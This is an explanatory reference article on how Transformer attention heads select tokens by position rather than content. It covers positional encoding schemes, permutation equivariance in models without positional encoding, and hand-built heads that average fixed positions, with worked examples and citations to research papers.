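# How Transformer attention heads select tokens by position instead of content

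## What does it mean for an attention head to select by position?

Attention heads are the parts of a Transformer that carry information from one token to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) proposed the Transformer, the type of neural network used in almost every large language model. For each token it updates, a head assigns a weight to every token it can attend to and returns the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. A head selects by position when it puts its weight on a particular place, such as the token just before the current one, whatever that token is. Some other heads select by content, such as an earlier copy of the current word.

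Most of what researchers know about attention heads that select by position comes from small artificial tasks, because natural language contains no purely positional data. As Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, a word's identity and its position are linked in real text.

### From tokens to weights

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for what an attention head does with these vectors. The head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector of every token in the context by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. The dot product of the query with a key is that key's logit (in practice divided by a constant,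 which doesn't affect the discussion below). Softmax then turns the logits into weights that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Softmax looks only at differences between logits. Add 5 to every logit of a query and the weights stay exactly as they were.

Which tokens count as context depends on the model. Under a causal mask, which most text-generating models use, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, it can attend to the whole sequence. Models that must give one answer per sequence often add a CLS (short for "classification") token, which represents no word, and take the answer from its final state. BERT, a 2018 language model, puts this token at the start of the text (Ke, He and Liu, 2020, *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language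 Pre-training*). *InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) instead appends it to the end as a learned vector.

Suppose an attention head attends to five number tokens, 2, 7, 3, 9 and 4, and the value of each token is the number itself. The query of the CLS token produces the logits 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0. The exponential of 10 is about 22,026 and that of 0 is 1, so the first three tokens get a weight of 0.3333 each and the other two about 0.00002 each. The head returns 4.00, the mean of 2, 7 and 3.

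These figures don't show whether the head favours positions 1 to 3 or the numbers 2, 7 and 3 wherever they appear. Swapping the 2 and the 4, so that the sequence reads 4, 7, 3, 9, 2, distinguishes the two cases. A head that selects by position keeps the same weights and now returns 4.67, the mean of 4, 7 and 3. A head that selects by content moves a third of its weight from the first position to the fifth, where the 2 now is, and returns 4.00 again. The output of the head that selects by position changes because, although its weights don't depend on content, the values still carry content, and the head's whole use is to pass that content on.

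### How position gets into the logits

A positional encoding is any signal that gives the model a token's position. The simplest is a table of learned vectors, one per position. The model adds these to the token embeddings, so the token at position 3 gets its own embedding plus the vector for position 3. The table has a fixed number of rows, so the model has no vector for positions beyond the last row.

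The original Transformer also adds a vector, but computes it from a formula. Position t gets pairs sin(tθ) and cos(tθ), with a different frequency θ for each pair; in a model with eight dimensions, the four frequencies are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that the dot product of the vectors for positions m and n is the sum of cos((m − n)θ) over the frequencies. It therefore depends only on the distance between the positions, although each vector encodes an absolute position. The head applies its query and key matrices before taking a dot product, so training has to find matrices that exploit this regularity.

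Instead of adding the position vector to the embedding, a model can append it, so that content and position occupy separate coordinates. Yu and colleagues call this augmented encoding. Theorists often combine it with one-hot position vectors, in which position t has a 1 in slot t and zeros elsewhere. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) does so. The positional part of the logit then becomes a table with one number for each pair of query and key positions, and training can set each number without changing the rest.

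Relative schemes leave the token vectors unchanged and add to the logit a number that depends on the distance between tokens. The language model T5 learns this number during training, while the scheme called ALiBi uses a penalty proportional to the distance.

Rotary positional encoding, or RoPE, represents position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a position term. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and many current models use it. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the difference between their positions. The logit is qᵀR(j − i)k, where i is the position of the query q, j is the position of the key k, and R(j − i) is the combined rotation.

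### The four terms of a logit

For encodings that add a position vector, a little algebra shows what a head must do to ignore content. Write x for the content part of a token's vector and p for the position part, and merge the query and key matrices into one matrix W. The logit of the query at position i against the key at position j is then

(xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ W (xⱼ + pⱼ) = xᵢᵀWxⱼ + xᵢᵀWpⱼ + pᵢᵀWxⱼ + pᵢᵀWpⱼ.

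The four terms are usually called, in order, content-content, content-position, position-content and position-position, with the query's part named first. Ke and colleagues derive the expansion for BERT, and *DeBERTa* (2020), a paper on a later language model, starts from the same four terms.

The content of the attended token, xⱼ, appears in the content-content and position-content terms, which sum to (xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀWxⱼ. For the attention weights not to depend on xⱼ, this sum must be the same for every token that could appear at j. It can be zero or any other constant, because softmax cancels a constant common to all keys. Geometrically, the query must be perpendicular to the difference between any two tokens' content keys. The two terms that contain pⱼ then determine which tokens the head selects. Their sum must vary from key to key, since otherwise the head averages all tokens evenly.

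In the first layer, the CLS token's vector c is the same for every input, so its attention logit for token j simplifies to cᵀWxⱼ + cᵀWpⱼ, where the first term depends on the token's content and the second on its position. For a head to select fixed positions, the content term must be nearly constant across tokens and the position term must be high at those positions.

How easily a model can arrange this depends on the encoding. If content and position occupy separate coordinates, W falls into four blocks, one per term, and training can shrink the unwanted blocks to zero without disturbing the others. If the position vector is added to the content vector, all four terms share a single W. Ke and colleagues consider this a design fault. They plotted the four terms for a batch of sentences in a trained BERT, found that the content-position and position-content terms looked uniform, and proposed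 a model that drops both. Their plots cover only one model and the vectors that enter its first layer, so they are weak evidence about attention heads in general. Some theoretical work also omits the cross terms, such as *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026), which defines the logit as a content term plus a position term. *DeBERTa* keeps both cross terms, on the grounds that a word pair's attention weight depends jointly on the words and the distance between them.

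RoPE does not fit the expansion because it multiplies where the other schemes add. Gu and colleagues describe the rotation as modulating every interaction between query and key. To ignore content under RoPE, a head therefore needs one non-zero key vector shared by all tokens. If the key were zero, the logit would be zero at every distance and the head could not distinguish positions. The shared vector can come from the constant vector that many models add to every key, or from a component that all embeddings have in common.

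The division between content and position is clearest in the first layer. In later layers, each token's vector already includes information that earlier heads moved from other tokens, and the division becomes what Gu and colleagues call a "structural lens", a way of looking at the vector rather than a fact about how the model built it.

### Position-only and content-only behaviour

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that works for any positional encoding. It treats the logit as a function of the content and position of both the query and the key. For a given input and query, a head acts positionally if the logit at each earlier position stays the same under every permutation of the key contents at those positions. It acts symbolically if the logits move with the contents. "Position-only" and "content-only"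 are plainer names for these two behaviours.

Consider a square grid with a row for each earlier token and a column for each earlier position, where each cell holds the logit that token would receive in that position. Only the diagonal cells correspond to the actual input; the others are hypothetical. If a head selects only by position, all the logits within a column are equal, because it doesn't matter which token is there, whereas selecting only by content makes all the logits within a row equal.

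A head can satisfy both conditions only if all the cells are equal, and then it spreads its weight evenly over the earlier tokens. For heads that satisfy the conditions approximately, Urrutia and colleagues prove that the variance of the logits is at most the mean squared change under the positional test plus the mean squared change under the symbolic test. So a head that nearly passes both tests cannot focus strongly on any token.

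The definition applies to a head on a given input. If the input is one token repeated, all the keys in a RoPE head are identical before rotation, so exchanging them changes nothing. The head then counts as positional on that input, even if it only matches words on ordinary text. The permutations also shuffle only the tokens already in the input, so a head could pass the test on a string of digits and fail once the string includes a comma. A head is position-only without qualification if it passes on every input, or in practice on a wide enough sample of them. At the opposite extreme, a head with no positional encoding acts symbolically on every input, because its attention scores don't depend on where a key is.

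Many heads are neither positional nor symbolic. For example, to find the most recent occurrence of a given symbol that appears twice, a head needs content to identify the two occurrences and position to choose between them. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a simple one-head model that solves this task behaves neither positionally nor symbolically on any of its inputs.

### Three ways to choose a place

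When an attention head ignores the content of its keys, where it attends can depend on its weights alone, the query's position, or the query's content.

| Where the head looks | Example | What does the selecting, with added position vectors | What moves the attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of positions fixed in the weights | The CLS token reads positions 1, 2 and 3 | A constant query against pⱼ | Nothing in the input |
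| An offset from the query's own position | Each token reads the one before it | The position-position term | The query's position |
| An index named by the query | A query token "5" reads position 5 | The content-position term | The query's content |

Fixed-index aggregation means averaging the values at a set of positions that never changes. Yu and colleagues give the example of a head trained to sum the first three tokens of a sequence. Their own term, "specific position aggregation", is broader because it lets the set of positions depend on the query's position. It therefore also covers a previous-token head, which reads the token just before the current one.

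Han and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative position by writing the target t as a function of the query's position i. Counting from 0, "attend to the first token" is t = 0 and "attend to the previous token" is t = i − 1. The two kinds of rule are easy to confuse in experiments where the query is always at the same position. For example, a CLS token placed after ten other tokens is at position 11, counting from 1, so reading positions 1 to 3 is the same as reading the tokens 10, 9 and 8 places back. Finding out which rule the head follows requires sequences of other lengths, where the two rules select different tokens.

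Urrutia and colleagues use lookup by a named index as their model of a positional task, although "by position" sounds least apt in this case because content plainly plays a part. The input is a row of symbols followed by a number j, and the answer is the symbol at position j. In the RoPE head they build for this task, every symbol has the same key vector v. The query for the number j is v rotated by the angle that realigns it with v at position j. The logit at position k is then proportional to cos(θ(j − k)), and with θ set to π divided by the sequence length, it peaks only at k = j. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) uses a related task in which the number gives a distance instead of a position, so the token "2" makes the head attend two places back.

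Whether a head of this kind counts as positional therefore depends on the definition. It passes the permutation test, since exchanging the symbols does not change any logit. It does not meet Han and colleagues' definition of a purely positional head, whose logits depend only on the two positions. Ke and colleagues' proposed model could not implement it in the first layer, because the head relies on the content-position term, one of the two terms they remove.

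## Why can attention that reads only content not pick out fixed positions?

Without a positional encoding, only the content-content term of the logit remains, so every head reads only content and cannot favour a fixed position, such as position 3. Adding heads, layers or feed-forward networks does not change this, as long as every token can attend to every other.

### Shuffled input gives shuffled output

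Let X be a matrix with one token vector per row, and let P be a permutation matrix, so that PX has the same rows in another order. A network f with no positional encoding and no mask satisfies f(PX) = P f(X). This property, called permutation equivariance, means that shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and has no other effect. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) proved it for the attention step, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) extended the proof to a whole network in four steps.

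1. The logits for X form the table XWXᵀ, where row i and column j hold the logit of query i against key j. For PX the table is P(XWXᵀ)Pᵀ, which has the same numbers with its rows and columns rearranged.
2. Softmax treats each row separately, and the sum by which it divides does not depend on the order of the row's terms. So if A is the table of attention weights for X, the table for PX is PAPᵀ.
3. The values for X are the rows of XM, where M is the value matrix, and the values for PX are the rows of PXM. The head's output for PX is therefore PAPᵀPXM. The product PᵀP cancels, because Pᵀ undoes the shuffle, and what remains is PAXM, the old output in the new order.
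4. The rest of the layer handles one token's vector at a time. This goes for the feed-forward network, the normalisation and the residual connection, which adds the layer's input back to its output. The whole layer is therefore equivariant. It passes a shuffled input to the next layer, which is equivariant for the same reason, and so on to the top.

If the model reads its answer from a CLS token in the last row, shuffling the other rows doesn't change the last row of the output. The answer is therefore permutation invariant, meaning it can depend on which tokens the sequence contains and how often each occurs, but not on their order.

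A two-token example shows the failure. Suppose the sequence is 2, 7, the task is to return the first token, and the CLS query gives the 2 a logit of 1 and the 7 a logit of 0. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the head returns 3.34. Swapping the tokens also swaps the weights, so the head still returns 3.34, although the correct answer is now 7. Later layers receive the same vector in both cases, so they cannot correct the error. If both orders are equally common, the best single answer under squared error is 4.5, which is off by 2.5 every time.

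### The smallest possible error

Yu and colleagues observe that a Transformer without positional encoding cannot aggregate tokens from specific positions. The symmetry also sets a lower limit on the error. The following derivation is original to this reference.

Suppose a sequence has T tokens, each a number drawn independently from the same distribution with mean zero and variance σ², and the target is the sum of the tokens at k fixed positions. A permutation-invariant model can use the numbers but not their order. Without the order, each number is equally likely to be at any position, so the expected value at every position is the average, S/T, where S is the sum of all T numbers. The best prediction under squared error is the expected value of the target given the numbers, (k/T)S.

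In the difference between the target and this prediction, each of the k target tokens has the coefficient 1 − k/T and each of the other T − k tokens has the coefficient −k/T. The tokens are independent, so their variances add up, and the mean squared error is

σ²[k(1 − k/T)² + (T − k)(k/T)²] = kσ²(1 − k/T).

Dividing the mean squared error by the target's variance, kσ², gives the NMSE, which measures error relative to always guessing the mean. The NMSE therefore cannot fall below 1 − k/T. This limit is 0.7 for summing the first three of ten tokens, the task on which Yu and colleagues trained a model with positional encoding. For three tokens out of a hundred, it is 0.97, hardly better than guessing the mean. It is zero when k equals T, because summing every token requires no selection.

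A content-only model can reach this limit without selecting among tokens. It gives every token the same logit, so the head returns the average of all tokens, and the output layer multiplies that average by k.

The limit requires the shared distribution, while the zero mean only simplifies the algebra. If the tokens at the target positions tend to differ from the rest, a model can use content to infer position, and the limit no longer holds. On data that meets the conditions, a model that scores clearly below 0.7 on new sequences must be using positional information.

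### Reading from the last token

Text-generating models usually have no CLS token and produce their output from the last token of the input. That token supplies the query, so the invariance covers only the tokens before it. A causal mask doesn't change this in a one-layer model, because it hides only later tokens and nothing follows the last one. The keys and values come straight from the embeddings, so reordering the earlier tokens only reorders the terms of a sum.

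Urrutia and colleagues prove a related theorem that holds even for heads with a positional encoding. Their task is to look up a symbol by its index. A one-layer model with a single head must fail at this task if the head acts symbolically on even one input whose symbols are not all the same. When symbols in that input swap places, their attention weights move with them, so the model's answer stays the same. But some swap puts a different symbol at the named index, which changes the right answer. For example, if the input is a, b, c, 1, counting from 0, the right answer is b. After a and b swap places, the right answer is a, but the model gives the same answer as before, so it gets at least one of the two inputs wrong. The theorem holds however position enters the logits, so it also covers a RoPE head that has learned only to match symbols.

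Liu (2026), in *Sparse attention 2*, trained a model without positional encoding to return the second-to-last token of a sequence. The model had an embedding, a single attention layer and an output layer. Liu measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and expected it to equal the vocabulary size V because the task looked impossible. A model that guesses evenly among all V tokens has that perplexity.

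The expectation was wrong for two-token sequences. Perplexity stayed at about V/2 for a while, then fell to a low value. The trained embeddings lay on a circle, and the query and key matrices made each logit a negative multiple of the inner product of two embeddings. On a circle, a vector's inner product with itself is the largest possible, so the current token received the lowest logit. Since there were only two tokens, this was enough to select the other one.

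In longer sequences this trick rules out only one token. With C tokens in the sequence, C − 1 earlier ones remain, and the head cannot choose among them by position. Liu reasoned that it picks one at random and is wrong with probability (C − 2)/(C − 1), which would make the best achievable perplexity V(C − 2)/(C − 1), where V is the vocabulary size. For C = 4 and V = 30, that is 20. Liu reports that the measured perplexities agree with the formula.

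The formula is a rule of thumb rather than a true limit, since at C = 2 it gives 0 and perplexity can never be below 1. If the earlier tokens are all different, a model that spreads its probability evenly over them has a perplexity of C − 1, which in the example is 3 instead of 20. A permutation-invariant model can do this, so the rest of the gap must have another cause. It may be the size of the models, since those for two-token sequences had embeddings with only two dimensions. The experiment does support the main point, that the head could avoid the current token but not pick out a particular earlier one.

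Copying a whole string is harder still. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that no one-layer Transformer with a shift-invariant encoding can copy every binary string of up to five digits. Shift-invariant means that logits depend on position only through distance, if at all, so the theorem covers RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE (no positional encoding). NoPE already fails at two digits, because the strings 01 and 10, each followed by the same separator, give the same output at the separator's last token even though the first digit to copy differs. RoPE fails because the distance from a copied digit back to its source depends on the length of the string, and one layer cannot adjust for that. They also prove that two layers with RoPE can copy strings up to a length limit that grows with the size of the weights.

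### How stacked causal layers recover position

*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) lists position embeddings and masking as two common ways to give a Transformer access to order. Tsai and colleagues proved in 2019 that masked attention is not permutation equivariant. Shuffling the sequence can move a token from the hidden part into the visible part, which changes a token's output.

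With a causal mask, a second-layer head can find the first token, as the sequence 2, 7 shows. If a first-layer head spreads its weight evenly under the mask, each token receives the average of the numbers up to and including its own. The residual connection preserves the token's own number. In the order 2, 7, the first token then carries the pair (2, 2) and the second carries (7, 4.5). In the order 7, 2, the pairs are (7, 7) and (2, 4.5). In both orders, only the first token's number equals its average. A feed-forward network can compute the difference between the two, and a second-layer head can put its weight on the token where the difference is zero. The second head still selects by the content of its input vectors, but the mask has made that content depend on token order.

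Removing all positional encodings greatly reduced translation quality in an experiment by Tsai and colleagues. They trained German–English models and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The model scored 34.71 with positional encodings throughout, 34.49 without them in the decoder's self-attention (the only part with a causal mask), and 14.47 without any.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found the same contrast in language models. Causal models with 1.3 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 13.10 without positional encoding, 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi. Models that fill in missing words, and so attend in both directions, reached 4.06 with learned vectors and 147.18 without positional encoding. The two kinds of model do different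 tasks, so their perplexities are comparable only within each kind.

Haviv and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict a token's position from the model's internal state. In the causal model without position encoding, the probes could not predict position at the input, but positional information appeared within four layers. By the middle of the network, the probes did about as well as on the model with learned position vectors, though they became less accurate later in the sequence. The model also depended on token order, since shuffling the tokens before the one to predict raised the average loss from about 4 to about 11. The researchers conjectured that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current one.

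Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that this kind of counting is possible. Their construction requires every sequence to begin with a start token. One first-layer head gives all tokens the same key, which makes their logits equal. The causal mask lets position t attend to t tokens, so each gets a weight of 1/t. The value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token, so the head returns 1/t (0.25 at position 4) whatever the other tokens are. The feed-forward network then converts 1/t into t. Heads from the second layer on can use this to compute logits with one part that depends on content and another that depends only on distance.

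The 1/t signal gets weaker at later positions in long sequences. Its value drops by 0.083 between positions 3 and 4, but by only 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101, so later weights must be very precise to single out position 100. Huang and colleagues (2024) also note in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that computing 1/t gives a model less than an absolute positional encoding can.

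The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Some positional information exists before training. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models Without Positional Embeddings*, Chi and colleagues (2023) froze a causal model at its random starting weights and fed it random vectors. Probes could still predict position from the model's states, and did so better with more layers. They attribute this to later tokens averaging over more vectors, which makes the coordinates of their states vary less.

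Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, doubt that this is the main signal in trained models. They trained six-layer models without positional encodings on short strings, with tasks such as reversing digits or reporting where a given digit first occurs. The models generally got over 90% of new cases right. After training, the size of the states no longer tracked position reliably, but the similarity between states tracked it better. Two neighbouring tokens average over nearly the same earlier tokens, so their states point in similar directions. Zuo and colleagues counted how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one. In the trained models, this was true about half the time for the embeddings, as expected by chance, and 80% to 95% of the time after the first layer.

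A signal based on similarity gives the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, and some evidence suggests that trained models use it as a distance. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns across models and found that NoPE models most resembled those with T5's relative scheme. This is consistent with the probing results of Haviv and colleagues, since a probe shows what information the states contain, not how the heads use it.

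The similarity between two tokens' outputs also becomes a weaker cue to their distance as the sequence gets longer. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) considers heads that spread their weight evenly, as heads roughly do before training. Around position 1,000, the outputs of two tokens ten places apart share 99% of their terms. The paper's formula gives them a cosine similarity of 0.995, almost the same as for immediate neighbours. If attention covers only the latest 64 tokens, the similarity at the same distance is 0.84, however long the sequence.

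This helps explain why some recent large models can do without positional encoding (NoPE) in the layers that attend to the whole sequence. Kimi K3, for example, alternates such layers with ones that mix mostly nearby tokens. Dawes and colleagues trained models of up to about 350 million parameters that alternate NoPE layers with short-window layers, and found that the logits in the NoPE layers were higher for recent tokens. The same effect appeared in models with no positional encoding anywhere, so it does not require the RoPE that most of their short-window layers used. However, a preference for recent tokens does not identify a fixed index such as position 3. They cite earlier work in which probes could read absolute position from causal models made only of full-attention NoPE layers, but not from mixed models of this kind.

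### Content that gives position away

The permutation proof compares a sequence with its shuffled versions. If the shuffled versions never occur in the data, failing to distinguish them causes no errors. Suppose the first three of ten tokens are always between 1 and 2 and the rest are always between −2 and −1. A head that gives large numbers high logits will then attend to positions 1 to 3 on every input, and the model can compute their sum almost exactly without any positional encoding or mask. Cirrincione accepts that token statistics can carry a positional signal but argues that an equivariant network cannot use it to produce position-sensitive outputs. This claim is right for a network that must handle all orders, but too strong for data like the example above.

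A head that reads only content can still attend to a fixed position when the same token always appears there, most commonly the start token. The start token is always first, so a head that matches its content always attends to position 1. If the start token moved to position 5, the head would attend to position 5 instead.

Fixed tokens elsewhere in a prompt can serve as landmarks too, even in models that have a positional encoding. Wen and colleagues trained a small two-layer RoPE model to copy binary strings and found that some of the first layer's attention weight went to the separator tokens between the original and the copy. They suggest that the model uses these tokens to work out each digit's position. Attention maps alone cannot confirm this, and testing it would require moving or removing the separators.

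The causal mask provides position information only when tokens differ in content. If a sequence repeats a single token and has no start token, every average over earlier tokens equals the same vector. All positions then have identical states in every layer, so a NoPE model cannot distinguish the third token from the thirtieth, however deep it is. The construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues avoids this problem because its start token differs from the rest, and the experiments by Chi and colleagues avoid it because their random input vectors differ from one another.

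## How does a positional encoding let a head select a fixed set of positions?

With a positional encoding, a query can match a key's position as well as its content. We can therefore set a head's weights by hand so that it attends to any fixed set of positions. The example below uses the task from the previous section, in which a CLS token must return the sum of the first three of ten number tokens.

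### A head built by hand

Suppose the model appends a one-hot position vector to each token's content. The head then needs three settings.

1. The key matrix copies the position slots and multiplies the content by zero. The key at position 3 is the one-hot vector for 3, whatever token stands there.
2. The CLS token's query, which is the same for every input, has the number c in slots 1, 2 and 3 and zeros in the rest.
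3. The value matrix keeps the content and drops the position slots.

The logits are c at the first three positions and 0 at the others. For k chosen positions out of T, softmax gives each chosen position the weight

e^c / (k e^c + T − k),

and each of the others 1 / (k e^c + T − k). With T = 10, k = 3 and c = 5, each chosen position gets 0.328, and about 1.5% of the weight leaks to the other seven together. With c = 10 the figures are 0.3333 and 0.01%. The leak never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive, but c need not grow fast to keep it small. Holding the leak at 1% takes c = 5.4 for ten tokens and c = 10.4 for a thousand.

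Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) reach the same formula in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*. In their one-layer model with one-hot positions, the merged query-key matrix is nonzero only in the block that matches positions with positions.

If the model adds position vectors instead of appending them, the logit at position j is g·(xⱼ + pⱼ), where x is content, p is position and g is the query multiplied by the transposed key matrix. The head selects by position alone if g·x is the same for every token in the vocabulary and g·p is higher by c at the chosen positions than at the rest. If the differences between token embeddings span r dimensions and there are T positions, the content condition gives r linear equations in g and the position condition gives T − 1. An exact solution exists whenever the r content directions and the T − 1 differences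 between position vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least r + T − 1 embedding dimensions.

For number tokens with a linear embedding, r is 1. Changing a token from 2 to 7 moves its embedding along a line, so g only has to be perpendicular to that line. This is harder in a language model, where tens of thousands of token embeddings can span all of the few thousand dimensions. If they do, no exact g exists, and the head can at best keep the content term small.

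### From a mean to a sum

A head returns a weighted average, so with equal weights on the tokens 2, 7 and 3, it gives 4 rather than their sum, 12. The factor of 3 has to come from outside the softmax, through the value matrix, the output matrix that follows the heads, or a later feed-forward layer. The model of Yu and colleagues has all three. A fixed factor works because k, the number of chosen positions, is the same for every input. If k varied, the network would also have to compute it.

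Multiplying the mean by k to get the sum also multiplies the error by k. Suppose the values of the other seven tokens are on average 5 higher than those of the chosen three. At c = 5, the attention that leaks to them raises the mean by 0.08 and the sum by 0.23.

For independent tokens with mean zero and equal variance, as in the previous section, the NMSE of the multiplied output is L²T/(T − k), where L is the total weight that leaks. With c = 0, the head averages all tokens, so L and the NMSE are both 0.7, which is the limit for a model that reads only content. With c = 5, the NMSE is 0.0003.

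### Two positions with opposite signs

Now suppose the target is the first token minus the second. A linear readout multiplies the head's output by one fixed vector, so the same vector applies to the tokens at both positions. Only their attention weights differ, and those are positive. Raising either token therefore moves the answer in the same direction, but the target rises with the first token and falls with the second. On independent tokens with mean zero and equal variance, a position-only head does best by attending only to the first token, which gives an NMSE of 0.5. Putting position into the values doesn't help, because with fixed attention weights it adds the same constant to every output.

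Adding a second head solves the problem, because the output matrix can subtract one head's output from the other's. Adding a feed-forward layer before the attention also solves it, because that layer receives each token with its position and can flip the sign of the token at position 2.

A nonlinear readout can also work with a single head. Suppose the tokens are digits and the head gives them weights of 10/11 and 1/11, which takes a logit difference of about 2.3. The digits 7 and 3 then produce 73/11, and a network that can recover 73 can also compute 7 − 3. Recovering real numbers packed this way takes many more parameters. Yu and colleagues estimate that recovering m tokens of d numbers each from an n-dimensional vector, with error ε, takes about (1/ε)^(md/n − 1) feed-forward parameters. For three numbers packed into one, halving the error quadruples the parameters.

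Using one head per relevant token avoids the packing. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (2025) studies a task in which each output depends on a few tokens that the input names. It proves that a one-layer Transformer can learn the task from a number of training examples almost independent of sequence length if it has at least as many heads as there are relevant tokens. The digit example shows that fewer heads can sometimes be enough.

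### When content leaks into the logits

If the head cannot cancel content completely, each logit contains a small extra amount that depends on the token. With c = 10 and extras of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 at the three chosen positions, their weights become 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301. The margin of 10 still leaves the other seven tokens with almost no weight, but it doesn't make the three chosen weights more equal, because it is added to all three logits and softmax cancels it. For the values 2, 7 and 3, the head returns 3.96 instead of 4.

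A leak that increases with the token's value does more damage, because the head overweights large numbers on every input and the errors don't average out. If the logit rises by 0.1 for each unit of the number, the tokens 2, 7 and 3 have 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 added to their logits, which gives them weights of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29. The head then returns 4.49 instead of the true average, 4. For a weak leak, the shift is roughly the slope times the variance of the selected numbers, which here is 0.1 × 4.67, or about 0.47.

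If the extras have standard deviation s and are unrelated to the values, they cause an NMSE of about s²(k − 1)/k. For s = 0.1 and k = 3 that is 0.0067, about twenty times what the seven unwanted tokens contribute at c = 5. For k = 1 it is zero, because a head that reads one position has no weights to keep equal. Content in the logits therefore causes much less error when a head copies a single token than when it averages several.

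Making the query longer doesn't fix this, because it scales c and the leak together. If the extras are 1% of c, then at c = 10 they are 0.1 and produce the mild unevenness above. At c = 100 they are 1, the weights become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head mostly reads whichever of the three tokens has the highest content score. For averaging, the query should be long enough to shut out the other positions, but not much longer.

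### How many dimensions the position vectors need

One-hot vectors use T dimensions, one per position. A single fixed set needs only one dimension, with a 1 at the chosen positions and a 0 elsewhere, and a learned encoding can take that form. The number of dimensions matters when the same position vectors have to work for every possible set, for instance because different heads read different positions.

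For that case, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) prove in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* that a number of dimensions proportional to k log T is enough for any set of k positions (the paper writes q for k). Each position gets a random m-dimensional vector in which every entry is either 1/√m or −1/√m. The dot product of such a vector with itself is 1, and with any other it is usually close to zero, about 0.08 in size when m is 170. Many more than m of these nearly orthogonal vectors fit into m dimensions.

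Sanford and colleagues use a query whose dot product is exactly 1 with the vector of every chosen position and at most 1/2 in size with every other position's vector. Simply summing the chosen vectors would give slightly unequal logits, because the vectors overlap slightly, and so the same uneven weights that a content leak causes. Wang and colleagues give the query explicitly as E(EᵀE)⁻¹1, where the columns of E are the chosen vectors and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying this query by α makes the margin between the chosen logits and the others at least α/2. Sanford and colleagues set α to 2 ln(4T/ε), rounded up, where T is the number of tokens. This keeps the error to at most ε when the value vectors are no longer than 1. For ten tokens and an error of 0.01, α is 17.

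The chance that random vectors fail for a particular set falls exponentially with m. There are at most T^k sets, and the vectors must work for all of them, so m has to grow with the logarithm of T^k, which is k log T. Random vectors need far fewer dimensions than a one-hot code only when the sequence is long. Wang and colleagues used 170 dimensions in their simulation with T = 200 and k = 3, where a one-hot code would use 200. But going from one million positions to two million doubles the length of a one-hot code and raises k log T by only 5%.

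With exact arithmetic, 2k dimensions are enough to select k positions at any sequence length. Give position t the vector (t, t², …, t^2k). To select positions 1, 2 and 3, the head can use logits that follow −(t − 1)²(t − 2)²(t − 3)², which is zero at those three positions and negative at every other. This polynomial has degree six, so a query can form it from the first six powers of t, leaving out the constant term, which doesn't affect the softmax. But its magnitude grows quickly, from −36 at position 4 to −254,016 at position 10, and low-precision arithmetic handles that range badly.

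Sanford and colleagues also prove that the number of dimensions times the number of bits per coordinate must grow at least in proportion to k. This is because 2k positions, grouped into k pairs, give 2^k different sets with one position from each pair. Only the query specifies which of these sets the head should select, so it needs about k bits.

### Sparse averaging and fully connected networks

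Sanford and colleagues designed their construction for a task they call sparse averaging, in which the set of positions is part of the input. Each token carries a data vector, its own index and a list of k positions, and its correct output is the average of the data vectors at the listed positions. If the data are 5, 1, 8 and 2, a token that lists positions 1 and 3 should output 6.5. One head can do this for all tokens at once. A feed-forward layer before the attention turns each list into a query and each index into a key, and passes on the data vector as the value.

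A fully connected network takes the whole sequence as one long vector. Sanford and colleagues prove that, for data vectors of d numbers, its first layer needs at least Td/2 neurons to approximate the task well. If the layer is narrower, some change to the data leaves every first-layer neuron's output unchanged, so the network's answer doesn't change either. Some list will include a token that changed, and on that input the network is off by at least 1/k. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time into a memory, have a similar limit. If the lists come after the data, the network must have stored all the data, which takes at least (T − 1)/2 bits.

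An experiment on a related task, looking up one token by its index, supports the same conclusion. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024), one-layer Transformers reached near-perfect accuracy within a few thousand training steps, while recurrent models failed to reach high accuracy even with 25 times as many steps.

The contrast with fully connected networks is smaller than it looks because it includes only the dimensions of the attention itself. Wang and colleagues point out that the feed-forward layer that turns lists into queries works as a lookup table and can be far wider than the attention. They avoid the table by including the finished query vector in the input.

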